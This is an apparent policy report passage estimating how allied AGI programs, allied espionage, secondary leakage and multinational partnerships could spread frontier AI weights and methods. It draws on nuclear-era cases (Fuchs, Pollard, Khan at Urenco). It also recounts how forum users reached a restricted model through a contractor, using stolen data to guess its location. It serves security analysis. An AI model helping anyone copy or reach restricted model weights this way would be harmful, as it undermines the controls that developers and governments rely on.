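Besides theft, the simplest way for an allied program's best model to reach an adversary is for the ally to publish its weights. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, has released models this way. A developer that trails has good reasons to do so, since free models attract users who would otherwise choose a stronger American product. Abecassis and colleagues would let the members of their partnership decide whether to release models openly, though they assume for illustration that members would license them.

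As long as Chinese companies publish models that are as good or better, a European release adds little to what a criminal can already do. That could change quickly if the Chinese companies stopped. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. If China ended open releases and France did not, a French model that had attracted little interest from thieves might become the most capable open model in the world.

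The risks of selling a model depend on the form of the sale. Customers who only send queries can distill the model but cannot copy its weights. If a ministry or a bank buys a copy to run on its own machines, as many would want to after the June cutoff, each sale adds another place where the weights could be stolen. Resale bans would be hard to enforce, because a file is much easier to smuggle than a server, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country.

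Knowledge could also spread through the program's staff. An allied program that never caught up would still train hundreds or thousands of engineers, some of whom would later take jobs in countries that the United States regards as adversaries. The Blueprint's plan to attract researchers from American companies increases this risk, because those researchers would know how frontier models are trained. The program's weights might then be a year old while its staff knew nearly current methods, in which case a spy would gain more by recruiting an engineer than by copying the model.

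A developer in a hurry may also neglect security, because vetting takes months and isolated networks slow researchers down. The partnership in the Blueprint would have a few central facilities but could link data centers across borders for some of its training, and it would regularly share research findings among members. Linking data centers and sharing findings are sensible ways to use scattered resources, but they would also give a thief more ways in. Haste increases pₐ, the chance that the program leaks, but has little effect on v unless it also brings the program closer to the frontier, so an insecure program with an obsolete model is still a small danger.

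### What could close the gap

A leaked method could help an ally catch up much faster than its budget suggests. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into something other than final training runs. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what works could therefore match the result for a fraction of the cost. At the Blueprint's 2028 prices, an ally that knew the method might need closer to $6.6 billion than $66 billion. It would still need a suitable cluster and engineers who could make the method work.

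How much this adds to proliferation depends on who else has the method. If it became public, Chinese developers would have it too and would gain little from stealing it in France. If only the Americans and the French had it, the French laboratory would be a second place to steal a current American secret from, perhaps with weaker security, and v would be close to 1.

The effect of AI-driven research is harder to judge, but it seems more likely to widen the gap than to close it, unless progress comes to depend on a few ideas that need little compute to test. The Blueprint argues that followers would probably fall further behind once the leading systems can do AI research themselves. Such systems need chips to run on and more for their experiments, and the United States has most of the chips. An excluded ally might also lose access to the best American models and have to rely on open-weight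 ones. Still, an ally with few experts could use AI systems to do much of the work of the researchers it lacks, which would weaken the objection about talent.

Training could also become much cheaper for everyone. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible AI markets. In one, costs fall sharply and many more companies reach the frontier. In another, each generation of models needs more money than the last and only the largest companies can compete. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheap training would make an allied frontier model much more likely, but it would also help China and many others build their own, so they would gain less by stealing the allied one. An allied program is therefore most dangerous if the ally catches up through an advantage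 that adversaries do not share.

### A range for the added risk

The table estimates v for a program that starts because of exclusion, over the five years used in the worked example. Each percentage is the chance that the program spends most of that period in a given position. Nobody has measured these chances, so they are all rough judgments.

| Position of the allied program | v in that position | Low case | Middle case | High case |
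|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the best open-weight models | 0.05 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Between those models and the American frontier | 0.4 | 9% | 25% | 40% |
| At or very near the frontier | 0.9 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average v | | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Added chance of a useful leak | | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |

The last row uses the worked example's assumed leak probabilities, 10% for the American project and 30% for the allied program. Even a program behind the free models gets a v of 0.05, because it may have a special strength or employ people who know newer methods. A program at the frontier gets a v below 1 because the thief may already have the American weights.

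In the low case, Washington restricts chips or AGI arrives before the ally's data centers open. The high case requires the ally to pool money with others, keep buying American chips, and either learn an important method or find one itself. The middle case fits the evidence from 2026 best, since even companies with far more chips than any ally have trouble staying at the frontier. The middle case's average of 0.18 is somewhat above the 0.13 at which the two policies break even in the worked example, and the low case is below it.

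An ally's publication policy could matter more than its security. If a program published every model it made, the 30% chance of a leak would become a certainty, and the middle estimate would rise from 5 points to about 16. An ally that reached the frontier might well stop publishing voluntarily. Washington could also offer a steady supply of chips in return for a promise to keep frontier weights private, a deal that would be much easier to negotiate than membership in the American project.

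## Whether exclusion would lead allies to spy, and where stolen secrets would go

An ally that never trains a frontier model can still add to the total risk by stealing the American one. Exclusion adds to the risk in this way only if it makes the ally more willing to spy, the spying succeeds, and the stolen copy then leaks to an adversary. In the worked example, each excluded ally had a 5% chance of stealing something important because of exclusion (s), and the stolen copy had a 20% chance of leaking onward (r). Both figures were placeholders, but past spying among allies gives some idea of how large they might be.

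### What France and Israel were after

France is the best example of an ally that set out to steal what the United States had refused to share. Philippe Thyraud de Vosjoli ran French intelligence in Washington for nearly 13 years. In *The French Spy Scandal* (1968), he recalls that in December 1962 his superiors ordered him to build a secret network to collect information on American military sites and scientific research. A colonel told him that the Americans "have refused to help us with our force de frappe", the French nuclear force. De Vosjoli objected, and resigned the following October.

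De Vosjoli's story has weaknesses. He had fallen out with his service, and he says the American nuclear deal with Britain had already enraged Paris by the time of the meeting, which he places in early December, but the deal came on December 21. He also offers no proof that the network ever took a secret. But the journalist John Barry, whose separate account appeared alongside de Vosjoli's, also found a plan to steal American technology. Barry traced it to Louis Joxe, whom President de Gaulle had put in charge of the nuclear force, and added that by 1960 France could not afford to develop everything itself. The motive was therefore partly exclusion and partly saving money.

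Later French spying went well beyond secrets Washington had withheld. *French Espionage*, a paper from a US Energy Department website, says the French government acknowledged operations against IBM and Texas Instruments to benefit Bull, a French computer company. Doyle (1993), in *French spies shop for trade secrets*, describes a 21-page French target list from 1990. Its top priority was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The spies were also supposed to learn how the Osprey's maker planned to market it with a British partner. No security partnership would have given France a competitor's sales strategy, so including France in more American projects would not have removed this motive for spying.

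*Economic Espionage* (Cooper 1996), a statement to the Senate from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes spying by five unnamed allies. One of them, "Country B", is France, according to a rumor repeated in an online copy of the statement. Country B wanted to make its own weapons, but its armed forces bought too few to keep its factories going, so it had to export. Stolen technology improved the exports and saved the cost of research. An ally that wanted its companies to sell AI abroad would have a similar motive. It might steal training methods even if it belonged to the AGI project, because the project would presumably forbid members to use its methods commercially.

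Israel was already receiving American intelligence when it recruited Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, in 1984. Pollard handed over more than 800 documents and about 1,500 intelligence summaries before his arrest in November 1985, according to Richelson's *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (2012). The CIA's damage assessment, *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), found that his handlers mostly wanted information on Arab and Pakistani weapons and on Soviet arms, and that they never showed interest in American military plans or equipment.

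Israel wanted more of the kind of intelligence it was already getting. By Pollard's account, the CIA once warned Israel of a coming terrorist attack without giving details, and he found and passed on a report that the attackers would use a truck with stolen French diplomatic plates. The CIA's findings rest largely on what Pollard said after his arrest, though lie detector tests tended to support him. They also cover only one operation. Cooper reports that Country A also went after American missile coatings, aircraft systems and artillery technology.

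These cases suggest that including an ally changes what it steals more than whether it steals. A member of an AGI project that had a vote but no access to training methods might spy to get them, particularly if it feared that a later president would expel it. But a member that could already use the best model would have less reason to steal the weights, which could do more harm if stolen than a committee's minutes. Inclusion would probably prevent some serious thefts, and only those count toward s. If 40% of excluded allies and 25% of members would make a serious attempt, exclusion accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points.

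### Whether allies could take it

Several allies have the skills to steal secrets. A leaked document described by The Intercept (2014) shows British intelligence breaking into the servers of two satellite communications companies in Germany, a NATO ally. The British spies listed the companies' network engineers and chief executives, whose accounts could help them get further in. American AI companies have stronger defenses than a small satellite firm, but those defenses can't yet stop the most capable states.

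An ally without a strong spy agency could still obtain algorithmic secrets. Country D in Cooper's statement had no official foreign intelligence service, but its companies gathered information abroad for their own use and passed much of it to the government. They were also quite successful at cultivating Americans with access to classified material.

Weights would be harder to steal than methods from a well-defended project. The ally would also need a data center to run them in, and would have to explain to the staff there where the model came from. Spies might therefore get methods more often than weights, unless the project started before its defenses were ready.

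### How a stolen copy leaks again

Secondary leakage occurs when someone steals a secret from the first thief. Suppose French intelligence copied the weights of an American AGI. The copy would then be on French networks, guarded to French standards. France could not let American inspectors check those networks, or openly ask for American help securing them, without admitting the theft. If a Chinese intelligence service then took the copy, the United States might never find out.

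If France stole a model, the file might be quite safe while six intelligence officers kept it on one isolated machine, but it would be of little use there. To benefit from the model, France would have to move it to a large data center and let engineers work on it, and each step would expose it to more people and systems.

Intelligence agencies do steal secrets that other agencies have stolen. The National Security Agency (NSA) calls this "fourth party collection", according to EFF (2015), an American digital rights group that summarized leaked documents published by the German magazine Der Spiegel. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) reports that the NSA read data that Chinese spies had stolen from the United Nations, and kept watching as they took more. The NSA also tapped into South Korea's spying on North Korean networks, according to Packet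 Storm's *NSA Hijacked Existing Malware To Spy On N. Korea*. South Korea is an American ally, so secrets stolen by an ally have reached another service, though in this case a friendly one. Other major intelligence services presumably try the same thing.

If an ally such as France hacked the American project, an adversary could use the same break-in to steal secrets directly from the project, without having to steal them from the ally. *Fourth Party Opportunities* (2015), a leaked NSA presentation, describes taking over or sharing a victim that another service has already hacked.

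There is less evidence that American secrets reached an adversary through an ally's spies. The main source is a Soviet defector whom the French called Martel. According to de Vosjoli, Martel said that a senior KGB officer had told his staff in 1959 about a planned French section for scientific spying on the United States, and that the KGB expected to see the section's reports within a day or two of their reaching Paris. De Vosjoli's own orders, which came three years later, included finding the locations of American long-range missiles. He thought this information would be useful only to Moscow and came to suspect that Soviet agents had influenced the orders.

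De Gaulle's office called the claims of Soviet infiltration "ridiculous and grotesque", according to *Ex-Aide Asserts De Gaulle Suppressed Data on Spies* (1968), a newspaper report. French investigators also objected that nobody had planned the new section until 1960, and they wondered whether the CIA had fed Martel the story. But when the investigators mixed forged NATO documents with real ones, every paper Martel claimed to have seen in Moscow was real. This shows that the Soviets were reading NATO secrets, but not that they would have received whatever French spies stole in America.

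American officials also worried that Soviet spies inside the Israeli government would pass Pollard's documents to Moscow, as Richelson says had already happened with secrets shared with a number of other allies. The CIA assessment discusses a possible spread to third countries, but the details are still redacted.

An ally may also pass secrets on deliberately. Cooper reports that Country A collected American secrets partly to sell or trade them to other countries for money, political alliances or new sources of arms. Country E apparently did not target American companies, but one intelligence agency expected that any technology Country E received would probably end up in countries the United States would not sell to. A government could hardly trade stolen AGI weights without risking its own advantage, though it might trade a training method it had finished using.

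All these cases came to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a stolen secret stays with whoever stole it. An r of 20% seems reasonable for weights that an ally is using. r would be lower if the adversary could already steal the same weights from the Americans.

### Giving outsiders a share

In a proposal for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to weaken the motive to steal by giving countries outside an international AGI project a share of its benefits. The proposal would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population. These countries would also get access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that trained very large models without permission or launched cyberattacks on members would lose its good standing, these benefits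 and all AI-related trade.

Giving a country access to the models would reduce its gain from theft, because it would have less need of a stolen copy. It would also risk losing that access if it were caught stealing. An American project could make allies the same offer even if it excluded them from governance.

The equity would probably be the weakest part of the deal. If the project were worth $30 trillion, outsiders would together own $3 trillion, split among nearly 200 countries. France would own around 0.07% of the project, or about $20 billion. If French leaders put the chance of getting caught spying at 30%, their expected loss of equity would be $6 billion, which is less than the cost of one frontier data center and would hurt far less than losing all AI trade.

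Even a stake worth trillions might not satisfy a government that feared the "total disempowerment" Forethought warns of. It would want protection from the project's owners, and shares don't provide that if the owners can cancel them. A promise to respect sovereignty has the same problem, because the more powerful the project becomes, the less anyone can do if it breaks the promise.

Theft might not solve that problem either, because a stolen model would soon be out of date and the ally would have far fewer chips to run it on. A government that thought this through might prefer guaranteed access or a vote on how the project uses its power. But a frightened government might steal the model anyway, to have a fallback if the Americans broke their promises. Benefit-sharing would therefore probably deter theft more effectively among allies that want money or reliable access than among those that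 fear domination.

### What a caught ally would lose

Past penalties for allied spying have been fairly light. In January 1990, according to Doyle, the heads of the CIA and French foreign intelligence agreed to stop spying on each other. The deal broke down after two French officials were found working undercover at the Texas company that made the Osprey aircraft. France recalled them. An American aerospace company withdrew from the Paris Air Show, partly because it feared espionage, and some American politicians called for defense officials to stay away too.

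Pollard spent almost three decades in prison, but Israel suffered much less. American pressure forced one of his handlers to give up command of an airbase. The theft also weakened Washington's bargaining position in intelligence exchanges, because Israel already had much of what the Americans could have offered. According to the CIA assessment, his handlers had told him that the United States was unlikely to act against him, and that Israel could contain the matter if it did. They were wrong about the risk to Pollard, but Israel did mostly contain the damage and kept its alliance with the United States.

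The loss of intelligence sharing can be more serious. As Martel's claims spread, de Vosjoli found that his American contacts were sharing less and less with him, even on routine matters. Barry reports that for almost a year from the autumn of 1962, NATO circulated only the most basic military information. But this was a reaction to Soviet spies in allied governments, and it affected every member. Spying did not lead the United States to withdraw its military protection in either the French or the Israeli case.

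Stealing AGI weights would be a far greater offense, and the United States has stronger penalties for it, including cutting off chips and access to models. A country that relies on American troops would have to take the risk of such penalties seriously. But excluding an ally removes one penalty, because the United States cannot expel it from a project it never joined.

### How much spying adds

The table gives rough ranges for eight excluded allies, and all its inputs are guesses. It assumes that the American project has a 10% risk of its own and that no parallel programs start.

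| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance that exclusion leads an ally to make a serious attempt | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that the attempt gets something important | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Both together (s) | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance that the stolen copy leaks onward and is new to the thief (r) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Added risk from eight allies | 0.4 points | 4 points | 18 points |

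The middle case assumes that most allies value the alliance more than the secret. The high case is closer to a world where governments believe AGI is a year away and the project's defenses are still weak. These figures use the narrow count, which excludes the theft itself. If theft counts as proliferation, the middle case gives about a one in five chance that at least one ally steals the technology because of exclusion.

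Four points are enough to affect the comparison between the two policies. In the worked example with v = 0.2, inclusion had to prevent about 1.3 parallel programs to break even, but with the middle estimate for spying, it has to prevent only about half a program. The nuclear record makes it believable, though far from certain, that inclusion would prevent that many. The risks of spying and parallel programs may overlap, because an ally ambitious enough to build its own AGI is also the most likely to steal one. Adding the two risks separately therefore probably overstates the case for inclusion somewhat.

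Some excluded allies would also probably be more likely to spy than others. Admitting New Zealand would prevent very little spying, while admitting France might prevent a good deal. Yet Forethought's list of founding members, made up of America's closest intelligence partners and the main chip-supplying countries, includes New Zealand and leaves out France and Israel. Washington may have good reasons to exclude them, since a government that would steal from outside the project might also take more than its share from inside.

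## How included allies can leak: the case for keeping secrets concentrated

A government can be loyal to an AGI project and still leak its secrets, because it may employ a spy, hire a careless subcontractor or run a network that hackers breach. In the worked example, d, the extra risk from each admitted ally, was 1% over five years. Two nuclear partnerships that leaked badly, the Manhattan Project and the European enrichment company Urenco, suggest that the risk can be much higher.

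### What each member adds

Suppose the Netherlands joined an American AGI project. It would send engineers, and its ministers would need officials who understood the work well enough to advise them on how to vote. Those officials would keep briefing papers in their offices and on their networks. If Dutch data centers ran the model, technicians, guards and equipment suppliers would come close to the weights too. Forethought's proposed project would put half its data centers outside the United States, spread across eight other founding countries. All this gives attackers more people and systems to target, even if every Dutch employee is as trustworthy as an American one.

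When all members hold the same secret, it is only as secure as the weakest member's vetting, because a hostile intelligence service can choose where to recruit. Washington could insist on common rules, but it would depend on each government to apply them. For example, it could not fire a negligent Dutch official or search a Dutch ministry, and if a Dutch citizen sold a secret in Amsterdam, the case would normally go to a Dutch court.

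A change of government can also turn a safe member into a risky one. After Portugal's 1974 revolution brought Communists into the cabinet, NATO restricted the nuclear secrets it shared with Lisbon, but Portuguese officials still knew the ones they had already seen.

The best argument for waiting to include allies may be that a project can admit them later, but once it has, it cannot take back what their engineers have learned.

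### The spies who came with the British

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and later became a British citizen. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an article on a research blog, argues that Fuchs started work before he had full clearance. It adds that some staff at MI5, the British security service, were later horrified at how carelessly the ministries had handled his case.

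In late 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a group of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's word that its security service had cleared them all. From August 1944 Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb.

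Alan Nunn May, another British physicist, worked at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. He visited the Manhattan Project's reactor laboratory in Chicago several times in 1944, until Groves refused a further visit because Nunn May was learning too much. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence written reports and small samples of uranium. He was part of the spy ring in Canada whose exposure helped the McMahon Act pass Congress.

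Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy, was a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington. In 1947 he became the British secretary of the committee that oversaw the atomic partnership. He never worked in a laboratory, but he saw estimates of how much uranium the three governments had and would need, which could help Moscow work out how many bombs the United States could make. He also had a pass that let him walk around the headquarters of the US Atomic Energy Commission without an escort. An ally with only a seat on an AGI project's governing board could leak similar information, such as how many chips the project has or when it expects to finish. This would help a rival but would not let it run the model.

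The Fuchs case also shows how little one government can do about a spy in another country. American codebreakers produced the evidence that identified him, but Britain arrested and tried him. On March 1, 1950, a court sentenced him to 14 years, according to *What's the Context?*. This was the maximum for the offense. He served about nine years, then moved to East Germany. The FBI could not question him until May 1950. Britain then adopted more intrusive vetting for atomic staff, partly to reassure the Americans, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

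### The Americans who spied as well

At least three Americans at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a physicist, volunteered information about implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched bomb parts for his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy ring. Historians identified the third, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The Soviet Union would have had agents inside the laboratory even if Groves had turned away every British scientist.

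Historians usually estimate that Fuchs's information brought the first Soviet test, in August 1949, forward by one to two years. The United States had first tested a bomb four years earlier, so without Fuchs its monopoly might have lasted five or six years. He may therefore have shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Admitting the British may not account for all of that loss, since Hall, an American, had also described implosion to the Soviets.

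But a second spy can be valuable even after the first has delivered the secret. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* describes how Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that early reports of Western atomic research were a trick to lure his country into an expensive dead end. Two independent descriptions of the same design were much harder to dismiss. The formula for total risk leaves out this effect because it measures only the chance of at least one useful leak.

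Those early reports reached Beria in 1941, before Fuchs or any other member of the British mission had gone to America. Some of the material came through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow. Excluding Britain from the Manhattan Project would therefore not have hidden the research's existence, but it would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, where he learned how the plutonium bomb worked.

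### Fuchs after the cutoff

When the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets in 1946, Fuchs returned to Britain and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center. He kept meeting Soviet officers until 1949, giving them information from the British program and things he remembered from Los Alamos, including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

Even the cutoff was less complete than the law suggested. In November 1947, fifteen months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, the Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for another visit to the United States, about two weeks after a British office in Washington had asked it to. That month, he and Maclean both attended a conference about which wartime secrets the three governments could safely publish.

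In the formula's terms, exclusion moved Fuchs from the American project, where he was part of d, to a parallel program, where he was part of pₐ. This did some good, because he had no regular access to the weapons that American scientists designed after 1946, but it could not protect what he already knew.

Hall's case suggests another way concentrating secrets can backfire. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Engineers in an AGI project that excluded every other country might come to fear their employer's monopoly too, and they would know much more than a foreign minister who sat on its board. Exclusion would then raise p, the risk of a leak from the American project itself. Nobody can say by how much, but one such engineer on a staff of several thousand would be enough to cause a leak.

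### Khan and the centrifuge designs

The worst known leak from a multinational nuclear project came from Urenco, which did not include the United States. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in March 1970. Urenco enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter and heavier forms. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if they run for longer, material for bombs.

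Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that European governments at the time worried that the American near-monopoly on enriched uranium could leave their reactors without fuel. Urenco was therefore something like a parallel program, built by allies that did not want to depend on the United States. The leak counts as much against a policy that leads allies to build their own project as it does against bringing several governments into one.

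In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. The security check consisted of a questionnaire, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Khan wrote that he planned to become a Dutch citizen and that his wife was Dutch, though she was South African.

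The fullest account of what Khan did inside comes from *Part 1* (2021), which summarizes a British archive file on the affair. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the Dutch were going to build. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped him translate them. Staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. *Time* adds that he compiled a complete list of the plant's subcontractors and suppliers. That list may have been as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan had little industry and the list showed where to buy parts it could not make.

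Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and set up a centrifuge program based on the European designs. He kept writing to former colleagues for more information. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then, Khan's network was also selling the technology:

| Country | What it received |
|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge blueprints in about 1987, and later around 2,000 components |
| Libya | Twenty complete centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more in 1997, then parts of a larger order for a newer type |
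| North Korea | Designs, a few complete centrifuges and a shopping list for thousands more, by Khan's reported account |

In the previous section's terms, this was secondary leakage. One theft from one subcontractor helped four countries, and Laufer (2005) cautions in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of Khan's dealings is still unknown. Experts disagree about which designs he took. According to a secret 1979 Dutch report cited by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, he also had access to a newer machine that was still under development.

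### Which rules existed and which failed

On paper, Urenco had strict rules. Under the treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), a Joint Committee with one representative from each government decided questions about classification and security. All its decisions had to be unanimous. A separate annex set out security procedures.

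Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, explained to Parliament what went wrong (Hansard, 1979). The three governments had agreed on minimum standards, but each was responsible for applying them in its own country. Citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the committee expressly agreed. The Dutch never asked the committee about Khan. They also failed to tell it that he had left for Pakistan, or to report the apparent breach until long afterward.

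Other failures came more from relying on the wrong rules than from breaking rules. The archive file contradicts itself on whether Khan had clearance for secret documents or only for a lower level. But Dutch officials apparently assumed that anyone with the right clearance could see technology useful for bombs. Ordinary vetting was designed to find untrustworthy people, not to assess whether an honest man's country might soon have a strong reason to want what he knew.

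According to the same file, nobody had grounds to think Khan was collecting secrets for Pakistan before 1974, when India tested a nuclear device. If so, the 1972 check might have passed him even if it had been thorough. An engineer who joins an AGI project in good faith could have a similar change of heart if their home government came to fear that it was about to lose all its power. Only repeated checks would have much chance of catching this.

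A veteran of the program told Nuclear Engineering International that the Dutch partner gave Khan so much information about the German machine because it was "in a hurry" to install the machine. An AGI project that believed it was racing China would also be in a hurry.

Khan's employers took him off centrifuge work in 1975, after colleagues became suspicious, but the British and West German governments learned of the breach only about four years later. Lamont told Parliament that Britain had "received no satisfactory explanation" for the delay. The delay may have mattered a great deal. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, argued that an earlier warning would have helped Britain see why Pakistan was ordering inverters, devices that can control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain did not restrict inverter exports until November 1978.

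The CIA may share the blame with the Dutch for letting Khan leave. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. If Lubbers was right, American officials knew about a leak from an allied project and chose to monitor it.

Britain had few ways to punish its partner. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, raised the matter with her Dutch counterpart in December 1979. In February the energy secretary wrote a letter, and the Dutch government said that it deeply regretted what had happened, according to Hansard (1980). Britain could not have left the project in protest without its partners' consent, because the treaty allowed a member to give notice only after ten years, in July 1981, and to leave a year later.

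The Joint Committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle and that the members had to apply them properly. That was a fair conclusion about Khan's case, but it did not prevent the next leak. In the 1980s at least two experts from MAN, a German company that worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints for an early centrifuge and for a much more advanced one. A rule about citizens of fourth countries does not prevent leaks by a member's own experts. Urenco did not sharply limit what contractors and consultants could see until after this second case.

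The consortium made the loss larger, because Khan saw a German design in the Netherlands that a separate German program would presumably have kept in Germany. It did not cause the carelessness, though, since a purely Dutch program might have hired him too.

### Foreign staff in American laboratories

Excluding allied governments from an AGI project would not exclude their citizens, whom American laboratories can hardly do without. Even the June 2026 order against Anthropic required a license before any foreign person could have access to the two models it covered, rather than strictly banning foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An AGI project that licensed foreign engineers individually would be trusting people it had checked, without having to trust their governments' networks and ministries.

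The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first reactor, was still an Italian citizen when the United States went to war with Italy. Hans Bethe, who headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, was born in Germany. A rule that admitted only native-born Americans would have kept out Fermi and Bethe as well as Fuchs, and it would still have let in Hall and Greenglass.

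An October 2026 criminal case gives some support to worries about foreign staff. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found a hidden recorder plugged into a television in a conference room that its executives used. Prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025. They later told the court that he had been in contact with a Saudi royal, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). These are allegations, and the contacts do not prove that he was working for the Saudi government.

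If the charge is true, it shows that a citizen of a friendly country can try to spy on an American laboratory even when his government has no part in the laboratory's work. It also shows the value of limiting access. The engineer had no permission to attend meetings in that room, and OpenAI found the device about two days after somebody installed it. But he apparently got close to the room on several dates, so the limits were not very strict.

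Removing foreign staff can itself spread technology. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading Chinese rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. In 1955 it let him leave for China, where he came to lead the missile program. A foreign AI engineer dismissed from an American project would likewise take home everything they remembered and have a reason to use it. Foreign staff are therefore a smaller risk if the project decides whether it can trust them before hiring them.

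### Reaching a restricted model through a partner

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, began in April 2026 with about 40 companies. A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos the day the project was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, stolen by hackers from the training-data company Mercor, to guess where the model was. They were still using it when Bloomberg reported the breach later that month, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

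David Lindner, the head of security at a software company, was not surprised. He said that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, and that every addition to the group made a leak more likely. This is the argument for keeping secrets concentrated, but the breach does not quite fit it. None of the 40 companies was reported to be the source. The forum member got access through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, so the breach could have happened even if Anthropic had invited nobody.

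As in the Khan affair, the weak point was a subcontractor. This incident was much less serious, because the users could query the model but not copy its weights. Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The White House also worried about a partner in an allied country. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Glasswing when it expanded in early June. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that the carrier's own Chinese business has only seven employees, though its parent group has large interests in China. SK Telecom denied the allegations, and nobody has reported a leak.

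Anthropic could cut off a corporate customer in a day because the model ran on systems that Anthropic controlled. It would be far harder to remove the South Korean government from an AGI project in which it held shares, a vote and a data center. But the episode also suggests that Washington can reverse the risk of supplying allies with a finished model, at least if it spots the problem early.

Model weights can be stolen in a way that had no real equivalent in the 1940s. Fuchs had to understand the bomb well enough to describe it, and Khan needed weeks with the documents. A hacker on another continent can break into a data center and copy a model without recruiting anyone or understanding how it works. Vetting staff helps only a little against this kind of theft. The number of sites holding the weights and the security of the weakest one matter more. An ally that sends 50 engineers to work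 in an American building may therefore add less risk of remote theft than one that sends nobody but hosts a copy of the model.

### How much one ally might leak

The historical cases give a crude estimate of d. From 1971 to about 1991, Urenco's three member countries had two known serious leaks, one in the Netherlands and one in Germany. That is two leaks in 60 country-years, or about a 15% chance per member over five years. The wartime partnership had an even higher rate, with Fuchs and Nunn May both spying within about three years.

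The British group at Los Alamos also had a higher rate of spies than the American staff. One of its roughly two dozen members was a spy, compared with three known spies among several thousand Americans. This comparison is a little unfair to the British, because nearly all of them were scientists with wide access, while the American total includes many guards, clerks and builders. A single spy in such a small group could also be bad luck.

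These figures are probably too high for an AGI project today. The two partnerships are famous because they leaked, so any average based on them will overstate the risk. The United States has shared nuclear weapon designs with Britain since 1958, and no publicly known leak from that arrangement compares with Fuchs's. Vetting is now much better than a questionnaire. Many spies of the 1940s also acted out of sympathy for communism, when the Soviet Union was an ally. China inspires less devotion among Western engineers, though it can still offer them money or put pressure on their relatives.

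The table applies three values of d to the worked example.

| Extra risk from each ally (d) | Kind of membership it might fit | Total risk with eight allies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A vote, the use of models and a few engineers at American sites | about 17% |
| 5% | Many engineers with access to training methods, or a well-guarded allied data center | about 40% |
| 15% | Full designs at allied sites and contractors, with security like Urenco's in the 1970s | about 75% |

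At 15%, inclusion is riskier than exclusion even if two allied programs start and any leak from them is useful, a case that came to 56%. At 5%, inclusion is less risky than that case but much riskier than exclusion when the allied programs mostly trail the frontier, which came to 20%. The 1% placeholder therefore looks reasonable for limited membership but too low for a partnership in which every government holds the weights or learns the methods.

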